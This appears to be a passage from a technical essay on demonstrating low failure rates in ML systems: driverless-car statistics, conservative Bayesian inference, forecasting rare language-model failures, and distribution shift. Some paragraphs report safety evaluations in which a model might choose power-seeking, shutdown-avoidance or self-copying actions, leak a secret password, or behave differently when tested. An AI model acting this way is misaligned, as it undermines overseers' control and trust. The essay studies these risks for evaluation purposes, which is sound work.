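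Waymo also has indirect evidence about deaths. It simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but simulating crashes that humans caused can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that human drivers don't.

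### Different software and different roads

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less certain results, and it notes that most of the miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable for judging the effect of the service so far, but it can be misleading for judging the latest version.

Suppose a new version of the software is no safer than a human driver. Over its first 10 million miles, it would have about two serious crashes. The pooled reduction would fall from 95 percent to about 91 percent, which would still look excellent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new version is better than human drivers, using only its own data, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so that might take a few weeks. Showing the same for deaths would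 take 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo would surely have changed the software again by then.

Zhao and colleagues tried growth models on this problem, using data on 528 occasions over 51 months when a human took control of a Waymo test car. Most of the models' predictions were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic until the researchers corrected them for past errors. The corrected models mostly agreed on a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover, which is useful for planning tests. But if the latest update had made the car much more dangerous, no growth model would reflect the change until the next failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against using these models to decide whether a car meets a very low limit on serious accidents.

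The roads Waymo drives on change as well. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its pooled comparison because it had driven too few miles there. The comparison now covers five areas, including Atlanta. In the summer of 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston, prepared to launch in four more cities, including Denver, and began trying out a new type of vehicle. Waymo says the cities where it built its record have no appreciable snowfall, so that record contains almost no evidence about driving in a Denver winter.

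The published comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, according to a recall report from the US road safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Data from hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how often the cars would make this error on freeways.

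### The worst prior that fits a limited claim

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could justify. Zhao and colleagues use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires only a single claim, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0001." Many priors fit that claim, and the method uses the one that leaves the engineer least confident after the test.

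Suppose she makes this claim about the inspection network and wants to be 95 percent confident that its true error is at most 0.001. If the test finds no errors, the worst prior has only two values. It puts the 80 percent at exactly 0.0001, which makes a good network as likely as possible to fail the test, and the other 20 percent just above 0.001, which makes a bad network as likely as possible to pass. Let θ be her prior confidence, g the goal of 0.0001 and ε the limit of 0.001. After n tests without an error, her confidence that the network meets the limit is

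θ(1 − g)^n / (θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n).

Among 1,000 such networks, 800 would have the lower error rate and 200 the higher. After 1,731 tests each, about 673 of the 800 and 35 of the 200 would have made no errors. Of the networks with no errors, 95 percent would have the lower error rate, so 1,731 tests are enough.

The table shows how the answer depends on the prior claim. In the car example, from Zhao and colleagues, the goal is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, and the limit is the human rate.

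| Prior confidence that the system meets the goal | Error-free tests for the network | Miles without a death for the car |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 80% | 1,731 | 144 million |
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| No prior (zero-error formula) | 2,995 | 275 million |

An obvious objection is that the result depends mostly on the prior claim. An engineer who is 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only a quarter of RAND's test distance, and one who is 95 percent sure needs no test driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the claim on a simple safety system that can stop the car without relying on machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to justify a prior strong enough for the reliability people want from driverless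 cars. The method's main benefit is that engineers state their whole assumption in one sentence, which a regulator can then dispute.

The method also doesn't let the engineer claim an error rate below 0.0001, however many error-free tests the network passes, because her prior claim gives no reason to favour any lower value.

A single death changes the result a great deal. Suppose a carmaker wants to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles with 95 percent confidence. After one death, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with 90 percent prior confidence. The worst prior now puts the 90 percent on the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, 10^−15 per mile. A car that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence against that rate. With a minimum of 10^−12 instead, the requirement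 would fall to about 2.2 billion miles. No feasible amount of driving could distinguish the two minimums, so after a failure the engineer also has to justify the choice of minimum.

### Designing around a rate nobody can test

Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up on demonstrating it by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need such a low failure rate. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A tester can support that figure with about 30,000 tests without a failure, provided the tests resemble real demands. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

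For the brake component, the engineer could require the network to miss at most one in 1,000 parts with dangerous cracks, and then pull every part it passes with twice the highest load it will meet on the road. To reach the earlier target of 1.4 × 10^−10, the load test may miss at most one in seven million of the dangerous parts that get past the network. She can't demonstrate that by sampling either. But the strength of metal varies fairly smoothly with load, so engineers can calculate the safety margin of a part that survives a large overload. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such margin, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much stress.

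The second check must also work on the parts that the network gets wrong, and those parts may be difficult for both the network and the check. Each new version of the network may let through different parts. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about cars, where a safety system's chance of success depends on the situations the main software gets it into.

If no adequate safeguard exists, the remaining option is to deploy the system in stages. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, for someone with no strong prior, extending a failure-free record by a tenth carries about a one-in-eleven risk of failure. Doubling the record carries a risk of one half, whether in one step or several. But with small steps, fewer copies are in use when the first failure comes, and people can investigate before adding more. Waymo, for example, lets its employees ride in a new city before it admits the public.

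How much risk is acceptable at each stage depends on the harm a failure would do and the harm of waiting. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on the cars being slightly safer, and the early stages are too short to show whether they cause fewer deaths. The factory can avoid this problem by having inspectors keep checking every brake part at first. The network's misses then do no harm if the inspectors catch them, and the engineer learns from each one what kind of crack she needs to add to the training data.

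## Forecasting rare failures of language models

A language model that fails on one query in ten million has about a one in 1,000 chance of failing even once in a test of 10,000 queries, but it will fail about 100 times in a billion queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a model in public use might process billions of queries every day. Under the zero-error formula, it would take about 30 million tests without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in ten million at 95 percent confidence, and somebody would have to check every answer.

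Researchers have looked for ways to get more information out of each test query than a pass or a failure.

### A failure probability for every query

Unlike the inspection network, a language model usually gives varying answers to the same input, because it writes one token at a time and picks each at random using probabilities it calculates. A query that gets a harmless answer 9,999 times may get a harmful one the next time. Each query therefore has its own failure probability. Two queries can both pass a test even if one fails on average once in 100 attempts and the other once in a trillion.

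Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five openly available models 313 requests for harmful help, without tricks to get around the models' safety training, and a separate model judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

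| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise a false alarm on about 63 percent of requests. The judge seems to be better than that, at least on Olmo's answers, because even if every alarm there was false, its error rate would be about one in 50,000.

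If the failure is one particular sentence, multiplying the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens gives the exact chance that the model will write it, without any sampling. A single run of the model provides all of these probabilities. A sentence of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of 10^−10, far too low to measure by sampling. However, the same harmful advice can be worded in many ways, and this method counts only one.

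### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set:

1. Draw m queries at random from the kind the model will face in use, and estimate the failure probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
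3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair the i-th highest with i/m, the share of sampled queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points: ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For n queries, calculate the score that a share 1/n of queries should reach, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability with p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

(The formula for ψ(n) in the paper has the sign of b reversed.)

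Suppose the factory's repairers can ask a language model questions, and the engineer worries that it will tell them to weld a cracked brake component instead of scrapping it. She estimates the failure probability for 1,000 of their questions. The tenth highest is 10^−6, the highest is 10^−4, and the fitted line passes through both. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies the exponent by two thirds, as from −6 to −4. For 10,000 questions the exponent is about −2.7, so she forecasts that the highest failure probability among them will be 0.002. The forecast is 0.017 for 100,000 questions and 0.065 for a million.

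The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values from many distributions follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* pattern, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. They support this choice by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with more training, so the assumption is plausible but unproven for language models.

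They also use the line to forecast two other quantities: the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5, and the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer. That chance can be high even if every query is nearly safe. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million probability of failure have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

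### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether users could get dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. Another language model wrote 100,000 queries for each topic. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training, mostly by calculating the probability that the model would output one specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000.

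Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all sample sizes. The next table gives the typical error, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
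|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

Of the forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, but the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average, so the forecasts are usually good and occasionally very bad. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve.

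In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated failure probabilities by sampling 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking each answer for a keyword. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, because it allows for different wordings. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but these failures had to be much more common, because 100 answers are too few to measure a failure probability far below 1 percent.

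They also tested whether instructions that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a particular job, such as sales or medicine, could make it choose harmful actions in multiple-choice questions. The actions involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question that Anthropic describes, the power-seeking choice was to create new policies instead of analysing the existing ones. Forecasts of the highest probability of a harmful choice under any instruction were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the sample has produced a probability above 0.5, and in those cases the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

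Such forecasts can be useful even when rough. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between a cheap model that could write many test queries and an expensive one that wrote better queries. The forecasts picked the better option 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the difference between the two was large.

### No ε and no δ

These results are not a guarantee, because the 86 percent success rate is for particular models and topics, and a guarantee's misleading-sample probability δ has to hold for any distribution of queries. The forecast also depends on the line staying straight beyond the last data point, which can't be checked from the sample.

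The engineer can get a real guarantee from her 1,000 questions, but a much weaker one. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of all questions have a failure probability above the highest in her sample. The calculation is the same as for a test without errors. In a million questions, up to 3,000 could therefore exceed that highest probability, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much. The straight line is used to estimate that amount.

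The forecast for n queries is the level that one query in n reaches on average. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the worst of n queries exceeds that level about 63 percent of the time, so even a perfect forecast is not an upper limit.

How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues' test sets were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their samples, because they had to measure the true values to check the forecasts. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. In the engineer's example, extrapolating that far would give a worst failure probability of 0.45, but nobody has checked a forecast over that distance.

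### When the forecast is too high or too low

In Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors, a line through the top ten scores usually gives a forecast that is too high when the tail really is straight. For a tenfold extrapolation in the engineer's example, this bias would turn a true value of 0.002 into a forecast of about 0.005. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and the bias fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

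The forecast is also too high if failure probabilities have a ceiling. A straight line never levels off, so with enough queries it always predicts that the worst one fails nearly every time. If training keeps every query's failure probability below 1 percent, the line will still eventually rise above that level.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They scored the conversations in five ways, including the length of the reply and the probability that it would begin with an offensive word. When they extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, the average forecast was too high for four of the five scores. They think ceilings on the scores explain much of this, although a further check with different sample sizes didn't confirm it.

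The dangerous forecasting errors come from rare kinds of query that fail much more often than the rest. If the sample contains none of them, the line describes only the ordinary queries and the forecast is too low. The forecast is also too low if the tail becomes flatter further out, so that very high scores are more common than the line implies.

Another test on WildChat used only prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability of an offensive first word for eleven models without any special training. With samples of 44 prompts, every model's forecast was too low for at least one deployment size. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, and it didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. A sample of 44 is a severe test because the ten highest scores make up nearly a quarter of it and may not be extreme.

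### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by changing the model so that the forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a collection of queries into a small sample and a larger set, use the sample to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast by making them more likely. In one illustration, a model had to keep a password secret. Before training, the forecast probability of a leak on the worst prompt was 35 percent, but the true probability was 93 percent. After training, both were about 98 percent. The main experiments therefore blocked any adjustment that would directly raise the risk on a query.

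With this restriction, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on a harder version of the password game in which a few prompts came from an automated attack. The typical forecast error on new passwords fell from a factor of more than 50 to less than 2, and the worst leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model directly to keep the password secret made it about as safe, but improved the forecasts less and changed its behaviour in ordinary conversations far more. In a simple navigation game with traps, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with direct training.

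The evidence beyond these games is thin. A first attempt with a model of eight billion weights reduced the squared error by a factor of only 1.4, which Schwarzer and Niekum attribute partly to a set of prompts on which the model already leaked too often. They don't count the improved forecasts from their first experiments with real prompts as evidence, because the models they checked mostly replied with rows of asterisks. The final test used passwords that were new to the model but kinds of attack that it had seen in training. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a known kind of rare failure predictable, but it doesn't test kinds that were left out of training.

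### Estimating each probability with fewer answers

The forecast requires a failure probability for every sampled query, and sampling 10,000 answers to each one takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the computation with *importance sampling*, in which the tester draws answers from a version of the model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference.

Testers can estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an altered version of it, made by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 200/(500 × 4,000), or 10^−4. If the testers had instead drawn 500 answers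 from the original model, they would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones.

The weighted estimate equals the true probability on average over repeated samples, whichever altered version the tester uses, but a poor choice makes individual estimates unreliable. If the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered version almost never does, most samples will miss that kind of failure and give an estimate that is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same criticism, arguing that building a good altered version generally requires the knowledge of failures that the tester is trying to gain.

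Angell and colleagues blend the altered model with the original so that the blend can produce every answer the original can. Hoeffding's inequality still doesn't give a useful bound, because with an equal blend at every token, a single 100-token answer could have a weight of up to 2^100.

In their experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 10^−4. They compared the estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query and left out queries for which those samples contained no harmful answer. The comparison therefore can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10^−12 they report for one request to Phi-4.

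The study also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to fail. A language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated failure probability of about one in a million in its original wording and 0.19 in its worst rewording. A developer who tests one wording of each request could therefore badly misjudge the risk from users who ask for the same thing in their own words.

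Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest failure probability among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. If they split the rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request appeared in both groups. In that case, the test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not whether it can predict the effect of new topics.

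Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Other methods do not use the altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) provides a general framework for generating rare outputs, estimating their probabilities and calculating the error. According to Angell and colleagues, it uses *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which moves from one answer to another and spends more time on those that a judge scores as closer to the rare behaviour. Its experiments measured the readability of simple stories written by a small model, so they provide little evidence about safety failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts computation towards unfinished answers that seem more likely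 to end in the failure. It reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety tasks.

### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied what they call *low probability estimation*, a version of the problem in which the randomness comes from the inputs. The inputs are drawn from a distribution defined by an exact rule, and the model always picks its most probable next token. Each input therefore either produces the unwanted token or doesn't, and the goal is to estimate how often a random input does.

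"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a small language model produces an unwanted token. The first, importance sampling over inputs, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for how much more often the search generates them than the specified input distribution would. The second, *activation extrapolation*, uses the scores that the model calculates for each possible token before picking the highest. The tester fits a probability distribution to these scores on ordinary inputs and calculates how often the unwanted token would score highest. For example, if its score is on average six standard deviations below the best score among the other tokens, and the gap follows a bell curve, the model would pick it on about one input in a billion.

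Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain random sampling. A potential advantage of activation extrapolation is that it can give an estimate above zero even if nobody has found an input that causes the failure, whereas importance sampling needs such inputs to weight. But the extrapolation then depends on the shape of a distribution far from any observed value, as Jones and colleagues' forecast does.

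An exact rule for the inputs makes clear what the probability refers to. Repairers' questions don't follow such a rule, so the engineer would have to write one and hope that it approximates their real questions.

### A kind of failure that the sample missed

Suppose one in 10,000 questions from repairers mixes two languages, and the model gives the dangerous welding advice half the time on these questions. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then all come from ordinary questions. The line may fit those scores perfectly, but the forecast for 100,000 questions is still 0.017, when the true worst value is about 30 times higher.

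Estimating the failure probabilities more accurately wouldn't help, because the estimates would still cover only the 1,000 questions the engineer has. Searching for failures would help only if the search tried mixed languages. If she thought of this herself, she could test such questions separately. Otherwise, she would need about 30,000 random questions for a 95 percent chance of including even one. (A model that behaves differently when tested causes another problem, since its failure probabilities could then be wrong even for familiar questions.)

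Her evaluation data would not show the gap. It would appear in use, as a group of questions with failure probabilities far above the line. Even with a perfect forecast, at least one of the first 100,000 questions would exceed the level forecast for 100,000 about 63 percent of the time, so a single such question would not be surprising. Ten would be surprising, because with an accurate forecast that would happen only about once in ten million times.

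Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability while a model is in use and updating the forecast as queries come in. This would let the engineer notice the group and find out what its questions have in common. But by the time ten of those questions had arrived, the model would probably have answered about five of them by telling repairers to weld a cracked brake component.

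## When inputs in use differ from inputs in testing

The mixed-language questions were part of the distribution the engineer sampled, so a larger sample would have included some. If the inputs change after the test, though, even an enormous sample drawn beforehand contains none of the new ones. Statisticians call such a change *distribution shift*.

Suppose the inspection network has a true error of 0.001 on March's parts. In April, the factory starts buying 1 percent of its castings from a new supplier, and the network misjudges every one of them because their surface is shinier. Its error rate is now 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011, so it makes about 110 errors a day instead of ten. A certificate for March with δ = 10^−9 would protect against this no better than one with δ = 0.05.

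### A bound on the damage

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A wrong verdict is an event, so

error in use ≤ error in testing + total variation distance.

Each distribution here covers photographs together with their correct verdicts, so a change in what counts as a defect also adds to the distance. In the example, the probability that changes most is the probability that a part comes from the new supplier, which rises from 0 to 0.01. The bound is therefore 0.011, almost exactly the new error rate.

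The engineer usually can't measure this distance, though. She can show that it is large by training a classifier to tell March's photographs from April's. If the classifier labels 30 percent of April's photographs and 10 percent of March's as April's, the distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. If the classifier can't tell them apart, that doesn't show the distance is small, because a better classifier might succeed. With a labelled sample from April, she could estimate April's error rate directly and would no longer need the bound.

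The distance can also be large when the network is as accurate as before. If a lamp dims slightly at the end of March, every April photograph may have a brightness that no March photograph had. The distance is then 1 and the bound is vacuous.

The *Wasserstein distance* handles the lamp better, because it measures how far the inputs have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the average loss rises by at most L times the distance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) prove a bound of this kind for ordinary training in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, and give an example showing that the linear dependence on the distance can't be improved. The distance is hard to estimate from samples when each input has many measurements, such as the thousands of pixels in a photograph. With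 d measurements per input and n samples, the estimation error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), so halving it with ten measurements can take about 1,000 times as many samples.

Li and colleagues also analyse training methods that prepare for a shift, such as minimising the worst loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. A larger distance covers more shifts but makes the model needlessly cautious if the shift is small. To choose well, the engineer has to know in advance something about the size or direction of the shift.

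### A second ImageNet

A subtle shift in inputs can have a large effect on accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using images from the same website and a similar period and giving labellers the same instructions. ResNet-152, a standard network, classified 78.3 percent of the original test images correctly, with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.4 points. On 10,000 new images, it classified 67.0 percent correctly. Across the models they tested, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points.

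Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Chance in drawing the new images can't explain the drop, since even a 99.99 percent interval for 10,000 images is at most ±2 points. If a decade of tuning models on the old test images had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the models kept almost the same ranking, and each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

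Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the replication measured image quality. It had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed the labelled object. That share is noisy, so some new images were less clear than their scores suggested. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Even so, the models did make more mistakes on the new images. The team that built the test set was careful but didn't notice this difference, which lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by almost thirty times the margin of sampling error.

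### Accuracy before and after deployment

Some of the best records of how models perform in use come from medicine. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, compares validation studies with clinical use for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The share of bleeds that commercial systems detected was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use, a relative fall of 8.1 percent, which implies a drop from about 95 to 87 percent. For epidural bleeds, which occur just inside the skull, the share fell from about 95 to 82 percent. The studies covered different hospitals and patients, so deployment may not be the only cause.

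*From prediction to practice* follows one model that predicts who will miss an MRI appointment. The model's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient who missed an appointment above a random patient who came, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a 13-month live trial on 5,882 later appointments, losing about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Prostate scans grew from 2 to 3 percent of appointments in the training period to 5 percent during the trial. The model's most informative input, the stated reason for the appointment, also changed. The share of appointments with no reason given fell from 13 to 15 percent in the early training years to 5 or 6 percent by a later stage of the project.

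Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, studied four clinical systems that nobody had retrained or adjusted after deployment. None kept its validation performance. Missing or late data were more consistently associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. The systems' *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, often drifted before their ability to rank patients did. If a network abstains when its probability is below 0.95, such drift changes which parts it judges and how often it is wrong about them.

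It is unclear how common such decline is. An often-quoted figure is 91 percent, the share of 128 combinations of models and data sets that degraded over time in one study. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns that this figure does not estimate the share of deployed pathology tools that will get worse.

### What changed, and what repairs it

The right repair depends on whether the change affects the inputs, the class frequencies or the correct answer for a given input.

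Suppose an old mould made 1 percent of the parts in the test and now makes 10 percent, but each mould's parts look the same as before. The engineer can *reweight* the test results, counting each old-mould part ten times and every other part about 0.91 times. With 100 old-mould parts in a test of 10,000, the weighted sample is about as informative as 5,500 unweighted parts. For a guarantee, she could bound the error rate for each mould separately. But even if the network got all 100 old-mould parts right, the 95 percent limit on its error rate for them would be 3 percent, which adds 0.003 to the limit on the overall error rate. Reweighting cannot help with the new supplier, because the test contained none of its parts.

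A change in class frequencies can raise the error rate even if the network handles each class as well as ever. Suppose the network misses 5 percent of defective parts and rejects 0.05 percent of sound ones. If 1 percent of parts are defective, its overall error rate is about 0.1 percent. If a worn tool raises the defect rate to 5 percent, and the new defects look like the old ones, the overall error rate rises to about 0.3 percent. The engineer can estimate the new defect rate without labels. The network now rejects about 4.8 percent of parts, and given its error rates on defective and sound parts, only a defect rate of about 5 percent would produce that figure. She can then use the same two error rates to recalculate the overall one.

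If the customer starts treating a 0.3 mm scratch as a defect, the photographs stay the same but some of the right answers change. Comparing photographs cannot reveal this and reweighting them cannot correct it, so the engineer needs fresh labels. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review, calls this *concept drift* and calls a change in the inputs *data drift*. It notes that labels are often unavailable in use, so people monitor the inputs and the model's predictions instead.

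If labels keep arriving, the engineer can adjust a conformal threshold continuously instead of deciding what kind of shift has happened. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). At the repair bench, the target miss rate α is 0.1, and the method replaces it with a working value α_t that changes after each labelled part:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

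where miss_t is 1 if the list left out the true fault and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working value by 0.009, which makes later lists longer, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one list in ten misses.

The proof needs no assumption about the parts. When α_t falls below 0, the list contains every fault and can't miss, and when it exceeds 1, the list is empty and always misses. This keeps α_t in or near the range from 0 to 1, which is possible only if hits and misses stay close to the target proportion. If α_t starts at 0.1, the average miss rate over 10,000 labelled parts is within 0.0091 of the target, even if an adversary picks the parts. But the guarantee covers only the average over time, so the lists can be poor for days after a change, and they recover only as fast as the labels arrive.

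### Available Guardrails

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of some of these repairs. They studied *gates*, which make a model abstain when its score is too low. A gate's *precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and its *coverage* here is the share of cases it accepts. Each group of cases, such as one type of request, needs its own certificate that precision is at least 90 percent.

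Whether the data can support a certificate depends on the number of groups and on how close the model's true error is to the limit. Suppose the true error among accepted cases is 5 percent, the limit is 10 percent and δ = 0.05 for all groups together. With only one group, the tester needs 179 accepted examples for an 80 percent chance of certifying it. With fifty groups, the tester needs 450 from each for the same chance of certifying that group. If the true error is 9 percent, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407, because a model so close to the limit is hard to distinguish from one just over it.

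Merging groups makes certificates easier to obtain. In simulations, a planner given the true error rates raised average coverage by 0.157 compared with groupings of roughly equal size. A planner that treated estimated rates as exact gained only 0.005, because it tended to select groupings whose estimates were good by chance. A split method, which created several groupings on one part of the planning data and chose between them on another, gained 0.060, but this was only 0.021 more than a random grouping gained. Unequal shares of δ added an average of 0.011 with estimated rates. On three collections of user requests, the split method beat equal-sized groups in 59 of 60 comparisons. The model still limits how much coverage any of these methods can achieve. A gate on a language model's calls to software tools accepted 79 percent of calls when the precision target was 80 percent, but only 17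 percent when it was 90 percent.

These certificates assume no shift. To see how they fail, Priye and colleagues simulated two kinds of shift on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. One raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30 percent. The other turned a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
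|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | none | 75.3% | not stated |
| 30% of requests out of scope | reweighting with the true frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident answers become wrong | fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident answers become wrong | fresh labels | no certificate | 0% |

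Without repair, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong, although the certificate allowed only a tenth. Reweighting met the target only when it used the true frequencies, which an engineer wouldn't normally have. In the last row, even the model's most confident answers were wrong about 10 percent of the time, so a stricter threshold couldn't bring the error rate safely under the limit.

Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that labelled 5 percent of traffic and checked two signals at 40 points, with a union-bound correction for the repeated checks. When 2.5 percent of confident answers became wrong, it detected the shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3 percent of the time. If each probe is one request, the monitor had about 100 labels by then, and the shift would have added two or three errors to the roughly ten that the certificate already allowed.

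### When the system changes its own inputs

A controller's output affects its next input, so one mistake can take the machine into a state that the training data never covered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on the resulting errors for a network that imitates an expert. Suppose the network errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, and a run has T steps. After its first error, the network may reach unfamiliar states and err at every remaining step, up to T of them. Since the first error can come at any of T steps, the expected number of errors is at most T × ε × T, or T²ε.

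With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, errors that don't affect later steps would average one per run. If the first error makes every later step wrong too, the average is 368, and 63 percent of runs contain at least one error. DAgger, a 2011 method, reduces the problem by asking the expert to label the states that the network itself reaches. If the expert could recover from any one mistake with few further errors, the total error then grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

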